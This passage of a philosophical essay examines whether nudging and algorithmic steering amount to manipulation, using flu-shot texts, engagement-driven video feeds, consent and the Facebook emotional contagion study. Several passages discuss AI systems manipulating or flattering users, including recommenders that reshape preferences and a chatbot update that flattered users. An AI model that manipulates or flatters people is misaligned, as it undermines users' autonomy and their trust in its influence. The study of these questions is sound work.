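At other times the phrase refers to judgements that people acknowledge, as when a smoker says he wishes he could quit. Sugden accepts that a nudge can serve such a judgement, but he thinks these cases are much rarer. He imagines Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows the dietary advice and usually picks the cream cake. Asked why, she might say that she can't resist it. But she might also say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better when she is older, that her fat grandparents lived long lives, or that experts keep changing their minds. A psychologist could suspect a bias behind each answer, but only in the first does Jane admit that she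 is failing by her own standards. Sugden guesses, without having tested it, that few people would give that answer.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replies that he and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism and meant the phrase to limit what a paternalist may do, not to rebut the charge. His model is a satellite navigation device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. He says many nudges work like that. In one example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets, so he is glad of his doctor's text reminders.

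Sunstein also thinks people admit to weak self-control more readily than Sugden supposes. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden answered that the question was very easy to say yes to, since it covered problems large or small in any area of life. It also opened by telling respondents that many people believe they have such a problem, which is itself a nudge. He preferred to count the people who use devices to restrain themselves, such as the panic button that online gamblers can use to lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, about 3,000 accounts a week were locked this way. The figure doesn't settle much, because one in 900 a week would add up to nearly 6% in a year if every lock came from a different user.

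The hardest cases for Sunstein arise when a person has no preference until the nudge creates one. In one example, Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about a risky operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose by refusing, he has the operation and is content. If the doctor recommends against it and stresses what he could lose by going ahead, he refuses and is equally content. Sunstein concedes that people's own judgements don't settle which outcome is better here and only rule out results that people would dislike. To go further, somebody has to investigate directly which outcome makes Thomas's life better, or find out what well-informed people choose without a nudge. Sugden thinks even Thomas's contentment is less stable than Sunstein assumes. On the way to the operating theatre, Thomas might read a medical website that frames the facts the other way and wish he had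 decided differently.

Both men agree that the defence covers Luke, and many people are like him. They disagree about which other cases it applies to. This disagreement matters more for AI systems than for cafeterias, because a system that can change what people want can create more cases like Thomas's. Judging a nudge by how people feel afterwards is the "final reward" objective, under which a recommender turns Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist. Sunstein himself is uneasy about this standard, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

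Judging by people's earlier preferences also has a drawback. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, liked talking on the phone while driving until some vivid warnings changed his mind. He is now glad he stopped, but he hadn't wanted to before the warnings. A cautious defender could insist on approval both before and after the nudge. That would protect Bob and still allow Luke's reminders, but Jonathan would keep talking on the phone while driving. Operators would also have to ask people what they want, because counts of flu shots or minutes watched don't contain that information.

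### How easy it is to say no

Hausman and Welch argue that an easy opt-out protects less than its defenders think. It preserves people's freedom to choose among alternatives, but not necessarily their autonomy, which Hausman and Welch understand as control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing "Brush your teeth!" during television programmes, too briefly for anyone to notice. Viewers remain free not to brush. Even so, Hausman and Welch think the broadcast may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than a fine for not wearing a seat belt does, because a driver who resents the seat belt law still makes up her own mind to obey it.

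In 2013 the philosopher Yashar Saghai proposed a stricter condition that deals with this case. He argued that an influence preserves freedom of choice only if a person who doesn't want to go along can easily notice the pressure, hold back the response it triggers, and act otherwise. The hidden broadcast fails this condition because nobody can notice it, while a text message about flu shots seems to meet it.

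How easily people can resist influence, however, varies with the person and the moment. A viewer who can easily stop a video from playing at noon may find it much harder at one in the morning. If time of day is part of the data, an algorithm that learns when people respond will tend to find the moments when they resist least. Being able to resist each message also doesn't mean being able to resist the system, because when someone ignores a message, a bandit algorithm can try a different one the next day. To fit Thaler and Sunstein's intention, an opt-out would have to let people leave the experiment as well as decline each suggestion.

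In a 2014 review of Sunstein's work, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different worry about dignity. He argued that even a helpful nudge may take advantage of a person's thoughtlessness, and said he would prefer help in becoming a better chooser. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, answers that nudging need not compromise dignity, though some forms could. He thinks a convincing ethical objection is less likely if a nudge has a legitimate purpose, is fully transparent and is open to public scrutiny. This is a good answer for reminders and calorie labels, but a weaker one for defaults that work because people don't get round to changing them, since announcing such a default doesn't make anyone think harder about it.

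### Boosts, and nudges that give reasons

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff have developed an alternative close to what Waldron wanted. They call it a boost, an intervention that trains people to make decisions competently. A surgeon might nudge a patient by mentioning the 90% who survive, or boost her by teaching her to turn any percentage into a number of people out of a hundred and to ask about the others. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest removing an intervention to find out which kind it was. If the behaviour reverts, the intervention was probably a nudge, since a skill should last. Boosts also need the person's cooperation, so they are hard to use in secret.

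There may be a long-term reason to prefer boosts. Schubert (2015) distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to make oneself into an agent over a lifetime, and worries about what public nudging does to agency. A single helpful default is unlikely to damage this capacity, but an assistant that arranged every decision might leave a person with little practice at deciding. Still, boosts take time and effort, and some problems don't come from a lack of competence. Luke already knows that he should take his pills, so a text message would help him more than a course in decision-making.

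The philosopher Neil Levy questions the assumption that nudging and reasoning are opposed. He argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, in a form their minds are built to respond to. A default can act as a recommendation from someone who has studied the options, and a doctor who mentions survival first may be hinting that she favours the operation. Someone who follows such a hint is responding to evidence. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine likewise argues that critics and defenders of nudging share a mistaken view of the mind.

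If Levy is right, the objection from dignity is much weaker against many ordinary nudges. But how good a reason a recommendation provides depends on how trustworthy its source is. When a feed ranks videos by whether a viewer is predicted to keep watching, the top position is misleading evidence that a video is worth watching, even though she may be reasonable to rely on it.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

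Sunstein has since put clearer limits on the defence of nudging. An earlier paper, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, called an influence manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. His 2025 book builds on this idea and proposes a moral right not to be manipulated and a legal right limited to egregious cases that do real harm. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a chapter of the book (Sunstein, 2025), compares some of these cases to theft, including hidden contract terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

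Automatic enrolment was also the leading example of a good nudge in 2003. Both cases use the same technique, which works because people tend to leave things as they are, but in the good case the money goes into the employee's own retirement account. A defender of the original view can agree so far, because the benefit to the person explains the difference between the two cases.

Sunstein also accepts that there can be ethical objections to nudges that are well meant but manipulative, certainly when people haven't consented to them, so a good result and an easy way to opt out don't always make a nudge permissible. Most philosophers would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, defences of the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. But Sunstein doesn't treat the right not to be manipulated as absolute. He thinks a doctor might do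 good by manipulating a patient away from a serious health risk.

Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives people who care mainly about welfare a reason to accept a right not to be manipulated, one that doesn't depend on dignity. Manipulation replaces a person's own choices with those of an outsider who lacks critical information about their life. That is usually true of officials and advertisers, but it may be less true of an AI system that has followed Luke's health, spending and moods for years. If such a system could predict what Luke will be glad of better than he can, this reason for leaving the choice to him would no longer apply. A defender of the welfare view would then have to accept manipulating Luke for his own good, or admit that the objection to manipulation never rested on welfare alone. Predicting what Luke will click is still far from knowing what he will be glad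 of, but the defence of the right shouldn't depend on AI systems continuing to lack that knowledge.

### The flu messages and the video feed

On this view the flu messages are permissible. Many of the people who responded had presumably meant to get a shot and not got round to it, like Luke. A text message is easy to ignore, and a health agency could describe the whole programme in public without embarrassment. A false warning about shortages would not be permissible, however many people it brought in, because the agency could not defend it openly. Part of the benefit goes to people whom the patient might otherwise infect, and steering someone for the sake of others needs a justification beyond paternalism. The main weakness is that the reward is the same for a patient who is grateful as for one who had good reasons to refuse and gave in, so the agency would have to ask people afterwards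 to find out which they were.

The feed is harder to judge as a whole. A viewer who wanted an hour of entertainment and got it is better off by her own judgement. The viewer who meant to sleep at eleven has the kind of self-control problem that nudges are supposed to help with, and the feed makes it worse. The first test case in *Manipulation* is a feed of this type, which maximises engagement and seems to addict some users, including many teenagers.

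Suppose a viewer benefits from her first hour of watching videos and loses a little with every minute after that, while the company earns advertising money throughout. For the first hour their interests coincide, and the company's motive does her no harm. After that, the system keeps choosing videos to hold her attention, because its reward still depends only on minutes watched. Defenders of the welfare view can approve of the steering in the first hour, but not of an objective that keeps her watching when it harms her.

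Sunstein and Thaler expected competition to restrain private operators, since a cafeteria that serves healthy but terrible food will lose its customers. They also acknowledged that competition leaves a business plenty of room where people's preferences are not well formed, and those preferences are the easiest to steer. An operator whose interest diverges from the user's is no longer acting as a paternalist, so a defence of influence aimed at people's own good doesn't apply to it. The safeguards also become less reliable, because the operator now gains from making the exit hard to find and from measuring satisfaction when it is highest.

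The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. If a chain rewarded its algorithm for selling an expensive, useless vitamin, the messages might be as friendly as the flu reminders and as easy to ignore. A customer could not tell from a message which goal had produced it.

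## The view that steering is wrong when it gets around people's reasoning

The second view judges steering by its method, whatever the goal. It holds that influence that works by avoiding or disrupting people's reasoning is wrong even when the result is good.

Anyone who holds this view has to say which influences get around reasoning, and philosophers have given several answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what manipulation is from when and why it is wrong. Two people can agree that a message is manipulative and still disagree about whether anyone should send it.

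One example can test all the accounts. Suppose a health agency's algorithm chooses among 20 reminder texts. Ruth, who is 68, missed her flu shot last year, and the algorithm's data suggest that patients like her respond to guilt. It sends her this text: "You skipped your flu shot last year. Don't let your family down again." Ruth feels guilty and books an appointment. She can see that the text is meant to make her feel guilty, but she doesn't know that an algorithm picked it because of a prediction about her.

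### Bypassing reason

On the most common account, manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. The clearest example is a subliminal message, like Hausman and Welch's toothbrushing broadcast, that influences viewers without their thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such methods are almost certainly far less effective than their reputation suggests, and that few ordinary manipulators do anything similar. Someone who sulks, flatters or nags needs the other person to understand what is going on and make a choice. Ruth, too, reads her text, thinks about her family and decides.

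A looser version of this view, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, covers too much. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, and an interviewer learns little from a job applicant's suit about what the applicant is like on other days, but few people would call either manipulation. A defender could reply that emotions are often rational, since it makes sense to fear a real danger. But then we still need a way to tell which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is what the account was supposed to provide.

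In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators often rely on their target's reasoning. In one of his examples, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick works only because the voters sensibly infer that a man who talks like this probably shares their values. They don't know about his doubt, so a defender of the view could say that he has subverted their reasoning instead of bypassing it.

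Gorin answers that reply with another example. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, the plotter spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then the plotter has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later found the plotter's diary, you would reasonably conclude that you had been manipulated, although every argument was good and you were right to accept it. Gorin explains that manipulators care only about whether a reason works, and sometimes a good reason works best.

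This is a strong objection to the claim that manipulation always damages reasoning, though it may usually do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a subtler proposal from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, who thinks manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons but make them respond badly. People then either do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. Ruth might fit the second description if she had good reason to get a flu shot but got it only to stop feeling guilty.

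### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their account works best for targeted advertising. If a psychiatrist's ads went only to people who seemed depressed, at the hours when they probably felt worst, those people would have no idea why they were seeing the ads. Susser and colleagues don't object to a doctor who advertises on a health website, where visitors can easily see why the ad is there.

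Guilt trips and nagging are the main counterexamples to the hidden-influence account, because they are usually open. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses this case against the account, since Janice may know what Mike is doing. A teenager nagging for a phone is also open about it.

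Susser and colleagues anticipate this objection. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, because people who notice an influence can take it into account when they decide. But noticing an influence doesn't always weaken it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketing expert who doesn't plan to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them, but she starts to doubt her decision anyway.

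Klenk also objects that, on this definition, a car salesman's trick isn't manipulation if the buyer is alert enough to see through it. The definition could also encourage governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid these problems but would still leave out Mike's case.

These objections show that manipulation need not be hidden, but hiding it can still make it worse. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call opacity and personalisation "aggravating factors", which tend to make manipulation more effective or harder to resist without being essential to it. Ruth's text is both opaque and personalised. She can see the appeal to guilt but not why she received it, and she couldn't easily find out. Whether her case counts as hidden influence therefore depends on what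 has to be hidden, as it does for most personalised steering.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that hardly matters to the decision. The standard example is Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs about his wife and makes him feel jealousy she has done nothing to deserve. Noggle treats lying as one form of a wider kind of trickery.

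The standards are the manipulator's own, just as a liar says what he himself believes to be false. The agency is tricking Ruth into feeling guiltier than she should if it thinks that missing one flu shot is a small matter, but not if it sincerely believes that she let her family down. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, based on how guilty Ruth really ought to feel. An algorithm can't determine that from data on who turned up for a shot.

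The main problem for this account is manipulation through pressure. In an example from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Mark tells his wife Carola to eat the food he has cooked or he will hurt himself. Most people would call this manipulation, but Mark need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, since she would have good reason to be afraid.

Other philosophers have therefore described manipulation as pressure that is weaker than coercion. In an early example, given by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in 1986, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but it leaves out Iago, who deceives Othello without making it unpleasant for him to refuse anything. Most of its defenders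 claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argued in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. This account fits a viewer who has decided to go to bed but gives in to one more video. It fits Carola less well, because she may be following her better judgement when she eats a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself.

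### Careless influence

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard for whether it shows that person any reason for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as *Rethinking Manipulation* explains, the older word wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. A simple test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. It seems that Mike, Mark, Iago and Gorin's plotter would all have done so.

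The account explains unplanned manipulation particularly well. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the winner. The site's owner may only want more sales, but the winning page may trick people or wear them down. Noggle's original account has trouble counting this as manipulation because the owner didn't intend to trick anybody. On Klenk's account, the owner's indifference to how the page influences people is enough to make it manipulation.

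Klenk's definition of manipulation may be too broad. Klenk accepts that a great many sales would qualify, since sellers usually choose whatever sells, but answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. An operator who steers people chooses a message because a model predicts that it will move them, which is very close to Klenk's definition. Even "Flu shots are available today" could count, if the algorithm sent it only because it scored best. The word "manipulation" would then be of little use for separating acceptable steering from the rest.

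An agency could try to avoid the charge by limiting the algorithm to messages that give patients a real reason to get vaccinated. That reason would then partly explain why each message went out, even though the final choice still depended on the message's score. This is a sensible precaution whether or not Klenk's definition is right.

Applied to Ruth's text, the accounts disagree:

| Account | Is the guilt message manipulation? | What would change the answer |
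|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No, because Ruth understands it and thinks it over | Showing it too briefly for her to notice |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if she has to know why she received it; no, if it is enough to notice the appeal to guilt | Telling her that an algorithm predicted she would respond to guilt |
| Trickery | Only if the guilt is excessive, by the agency's standards or objective ones | Wording that produces no more guilt than the situation deserves |
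| Pressure | Slightly, since ignoring it costs her only a bad feeling | Sending it every day until she gives in |
| Careless influence | Yes, because the algorithm would have sent any text with the same predicted effect | Allowing only texts that the agency selected for the reasons they give |

More facts about Ruth wouldn't settle all of this. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no exact definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that identifying the feature that made people complain, and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable, often matters more than agreeing on a definition. That is good advice for operators, who can use the right-hand column of the table as a list of things to fix.

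### True facts, chosen for their effect

Suppose the agency withdraws the guilt message and permits only true, relevant information. Because Ruth has a new grandson, the algorithm now tells her that flu can be dangerous for babies. It tells her neighbour that he could lose a week's pay if he catches flu. Both facts are good reasons to get a shot.

A person can manipulate someone by choosing which truths to tell. In another of Gorin's examples, Ms Jackson is 90, seriously ill and determined to have an expensive treatment. Her doctor thinks it would be futile and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to upset her by saying so. He tells her that 10% of patients who have the treatment don't survive, when he could have said just as truthfully that 90% do. She decides the risk is too high and refuses the treatment. Gorin thinks, plausibly, that the doctor has manipulated her.

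But everyone who gives advice has to leave things out. A doctor with ten minutes can't mention everything. Advisers who want to inform you choose the facts that bear on your decision, including unwelcome ones. An algorithm rewarded for flu shots selects the messages that lead to more shots. If a message advising people with a certain allergy to speak to a doctor first lowers the number of shots, the algorithm will learn not to send it, even to people who have the allergy. The agency can prevent this only by requiring the warning or changing the reward.

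Personalisation makes such gaps harder to notice, as it does with defaults, because no patient sees what the others were told. Checking each message for accuracy wouldn't reveal them, because every message would pass. Klenk also doubts that software can recognise manipulation from wording alone, since "You promised to give it to me!" might be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint.

A better test is whether people would decide the same way if they knew what the sender had left out and why. Ms Jackson would presumably have kept demanding the treatment. Ruth might read the whole leaflet and still want the shot, in which case the selection did little to distort her decision. The test must also cover omitted facts about the sender. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming and knows that most voters oppose her plans. She adopts popular policies on everything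 else, argues for them persuasively and wins. Even if those policies are excellent, many of her supporters would have voted differently if they had known why she was running.

An operator can't run this test on every person, but it can run it on a sample. It could show some patients the full list of facts and compare their decisions with those of patients who saw only the algorithm's selection. If many more people refuse after seeing the full list, the selection probably changed patients' decisions as well as saving them time.

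### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Most philosophers assume that manipulators intend something. Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating a friend by saying you hadn't realised you were doing it. The algorithm that wrote to Ruth has numerical weights and a reward, and nobody at the agency decided to make her feel guilty. So it is unclear who manipulated her, if anyone did.

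One answer is to look for the intention in the operator. Baron thinks someone can manipulate people without consciously planning to, if they aim to get people to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it. An agency that adds a guilt message to the pool and lets the algorithm find the people most sensitive to it seems reckless in this sense. This answer makes somebody accountable, but it doesn't cover a careful operator whose system finds a strategy that nobody could have foreseen.

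In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation by AI can differ: incentives to change people, intent, covertness and harm. They count a system as having intent if its behaviour is best understood as the product of reasoning or planning about how to affect some objective. They stress that this definition applies whether or not the system has a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the designers.

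An incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative, since the system may not act on it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could, by a very unlikely accident, do what a manipulator would. The intent axis is meant to separate such accidents from systematic behavior.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a way to make intent measurable, using a definition that the researcher Hal Ashton adapted from criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Ruth's algorithm had 19 other texts to choose from, receives data on who gets a shot, predicted that this text would make a shot more likely, and earns a reward when she gets one. If a prediction counts as foresight, the algorithm intended the flu shot. It did not intend her guilt,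 because it has no data on what she feels. The algorithm therefore did not manipulate Ruth if manipulation requires an intention to exploit a weakness, but it did if manipulation requires only an aim and indifference to the means.

The remaining axes are difficult to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but people may misunderstand how it works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were at the start would imply that a news service harms its readers by informing them. Ruth's case scores high on incentives and partly on covertness, but low on harm if she is glad she went.

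An account of manipulation can also leave out intentions altogether. Klenk suggests asking what a means of influence is for. The function of the "watch next video" prompt on a video site is to keep people watching. If that function doesn't include showing viewers a reason to watch, then on this view the prompt is manipulative, whatever anyone intended. Other philosophers reserve the strict sense of "manipulation" for beings with intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm, who speaks of "manipulation-like" influence.

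Chatbots make the question more pressing. In early 2024 Klenk treated chatbots trained to influence people as a future possibility. The experiments with simulated users described earlier were published later that year, and in 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Klenk's example is a digital health assistant that reads a user's purchase history and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from an agent, even when they know it doesn't. A rebuke from software may therefore hurt much as a friend's would, and its moral importance doesn't depend on whether the software meant it.

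Separating whether an influence is manipulative from who is to blame for it makes much of this dispute easier. How the message was selected and how it works on Ruth can settle whether it is manipulative. Blame depends on what the people at the agency knew, what they could have checked and what they did once they found out. An operator who couldn't have foreseen a manipulative strategy may be blameless at first, but not if they see the evidence and leave the system running.

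### Why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is

Susser and colleagues think manipulation is wrong chiefly because it undermines autonomy. It can lead people toward goals they haven't chosen, and it can make them act for reasons that aren't their own. They hold that even helpful manipulation does some harm, because it damages the process of deciding. They ask readers to imagine that a bad habit someone has fought all their life disappears overnight. The person would be delighted, but also confused and suspicious about what had happened.

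Others doubt that manipulation always reduces autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to test that claim. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since it is common in courtship.

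A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia shows the difficulty. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has protected a choice she made freely, but it would have been better if he had found another way. A defender of the autonomy explanation can say that Irving briefly reduced her autonomy to protect it in the long run.

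Another explanation is that manipulation is disrespectful. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", valuing them for their effect on people and not for whether they justify anything. Renzo adds that manipulators use a person's own reasoning for somebody else's ends. He thinks even a kind manipulator like Irving does this, because he imposes on Tonya the end of achieving her goal. Disrespect seems to explain the regret about Irving better than a temporary loss of autonomy does. The explanation also fits an algorithm that ranks reasons by how many people they move, though the disrespect has to be the operator's, since an algorithm cannot respect anyone.

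Harm to the target makes manipulation worse, but it can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong if helpful manipulation is also objectionable. Sophie Gibert argues, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases always violate some other right. For a false warning about shortages, that might be a right not to be deceived. The right is harder to name in Ruth's case, but the best candidate may be a right to privacy, if the agency used her past reactions to learn where she is sensitive.

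Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems justified. One explanation is that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Another is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and the presumption sometimes doesn't apply at all, as when a footballer feints or a film makes its audience cry. Baron combines the two explanations. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small insincerities that make social life easier.

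The most plausible of these positions seems to be that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that the presumption can fail or be outweighed. This does little to justify steering whole populations, however. Susser and colleagues allow that saving a life might justify manipulation, but they expect such cases to be rare, and they worry about how ordinary online manipulation could become. A justification for manipulating someone in an emergency doesn't extend to sending daily messages to millions of people.

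Unlike Irving, operators can also measure what manipulation gains them. Suppose Ruth's guilt message brings in 62 of every 1,000 recipients and a plain reminder brings in 60. The agency would be playing on the guilt of a thousand people for two extra shots. If the reminder brought in only 20, the agency would have a serious argument for the guilt message, though it would still have to look for a better honest message first.

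### Judging the flu messages and the feed by their methods

A plain reminder that flu shots are available passes nearly every test. Patients understand it, it gives them a true and relevant fact, and it puts almost no pressure on them. It might count as manipulation only under Klenk's account, and then in a harmless form. The phrase "waiting for you" is slightly worse if it works by falsely suggesting exclusivity. The agency would need to justify Ruth's guilt message, or any selection of facts that leaves out a warning the patient needs, and it probably can't.

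This view permits some of what the feed does. If a viewer enjoys films about sailing and the app puts a good one at the top, she has a reason to watch it. A misleading cover picture, however, is trickery, and a prompt that keeps her watching at one in the morning, after she has decided to sleep, exploits a lapse in self-control even if she notices it. A company that rewards its system only for minutes watched is indifferent to whether those minutes come from the good film or the late-night prompt. On this view, such a feed is partly manipulative, and the company can't excuse it by saying that nobody planned the worst parts.

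If we judge steering by its method, some messages in the vaccination programme are therefore wrong and some recommendations in the feed are acceptable. The vaccination programme is still better, mainly because people can check it. The Walmart trial used 22 messages, which an ethics committee could read in a few minutes. A video app picks another video for each viewer every few seconds, from a stock too large for any committee to watch. A health agency would lose most of its advantage over the app if it let a language model write a new message for every patient.

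## The view that consent separates influence from manipulation

The third view holds that the same technique can be acceptable or manipulative depending on whether the person receiving the message authorised it. It leaves the decision about a reminder text to the patient, whereas an ethics committee that reads every text may reject some that a particular patient would have been glad to get.

Suppose Omar wants to take up running but knows he will make excuses. He installs an app to push him, and when he stays in bed, it sends messages meant to make him feel guilty. He could reasonably complain if his health insurer sent the same messages without asking, but he has no such complaint against the app, because he installed it for that purpose. Similarly, a surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to an operation. Consent also explains why people pay personal trainers to nag them, although nagging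 is a standard example of manipulation.

A friend may argue with Omar about politics without asking first, and a pharmacy may put up a sign about flu shots. Consent matters only for influence that would otherwise wrong him, such as a guilt trip or a search for his weak moments. Defenders of the consent view therefore still need an account of which methods are objectionable, and they can borrow one from the second view. They add that the person being influenced can waive the objection.

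### What a person can agree to

Omar's agreement could take several forms, and an operator who has one of them may lack the others.

| Kind of consent | What Omar does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To each message | Taps "yes" before each guilt message | Very little, but few people would put up with so many requests |
| To a method | Allows guilt messages | What the app will use guilt for, such as selling him shoes |
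| To a goal | Asks the app to get him running three times a week | Which methods it will use, such as lying about how far his friends have run |
| Advance self-binding | Tells the app on Sunday to ignore him if he cancels Monday's alarm | Whether he will have a good reason to cancel on Monday |
| Hypothetical consent | Nothing, but the operator believes he would agree if asked | Whether the operator is right |
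| Approval after the fact | Says he is glad of messages he never asked for | Whether the messages produced his approval |

The difference between a goal and a method matters most for AI systems, because an algorithm that optimises a goal will try any method its operator allows. A careful agreement would specify the goal and rule out some methods.

Philosophers call advance self-binding a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Carroll and colleagues give a modern case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The sailors had an easier task than the assistant because they knew that the song distorted Ulysses's judgement and that the effect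 would pass. Alice may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided after some thought that she had been too strict. A better contract would include a way out, such as a rule that any cancellation takes effect after a day, since most cravings would pass in that time but a considered change of mind would remain.

Hypothetical consent is much weaker than actual consent. Doctors rely on it when a patient is unconscious and they can't ask, but an operator who is already sending someone messages can nearly always ask. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and his objection is stronger when the operator profits from guessing that people would say yes.

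### What makes consent valid

In medicine, consent is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, understands what the doctor proposes, agrees freely and remains free to withdraw. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Defining manipulation as influence without valid consent is therefore circular, because we would have to identify manipulation before we could tell whether the consent was valid. Treating consent as a waiver avoids this circularity if the way the operator asks for consent is judged by some other standard, such as the ones philosophers use to judge methods of influence.

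Terms of service rarely meet these conditions. A new user accepts a long document before she has tried the service, and if she objects to one clause, she usually has to give up the whole service and perhaps contact with friends who use it. The document mostly covers what the company may do with her data and seldom covers what the company will try to get her to do, although one sentence would often be enough. The terms for Omar's app could include, "We will try to make you feel guilty when you skip a run." A video company's terms could include, "We pick the videos that we predict will keep you watching longest."

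Silence is even weaker evidence of consent. Many people will probably leave a pre-ticked consent box as it is, just as employees stay in a retirement plan after being enrolled automatically, so the number of ticked boxes is little evidence of how many people agree.

Consent can also go out of date. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, criticise rules that classify people as vulnerable or not only once, for instance at registration, because someone who is not vulnerable in January may be so in March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. Likewise, if Omar becomes depressed in March, the guilt messages he asked for in January could hurt him badly, so the app should ask him from time to time whether he still wants them and let him stop them with one tap.

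### Facebook's emotional contagion study

In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment on 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread through its News Feed, where an algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts people saw. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out whenever the feed loaded, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

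People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions are contagious even without direct contact, but word counts measure what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt.

They defended the study by saying that no researcher saw the text of any post and that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy when they join, "constituting informed consent for this research". Many users were angry when they learned about the experiment. Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, which had published the study, responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). He explains that American rules for research on people generally call for informed consent and a chance to opt out, but that Facebook, as a private company, didn't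 have to follow them. Cornell University, where the other two researchers worked, had decided that its review programme didn't cover an experiment that Facebook ran for internal purposes. Verma stood by the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and opting out.

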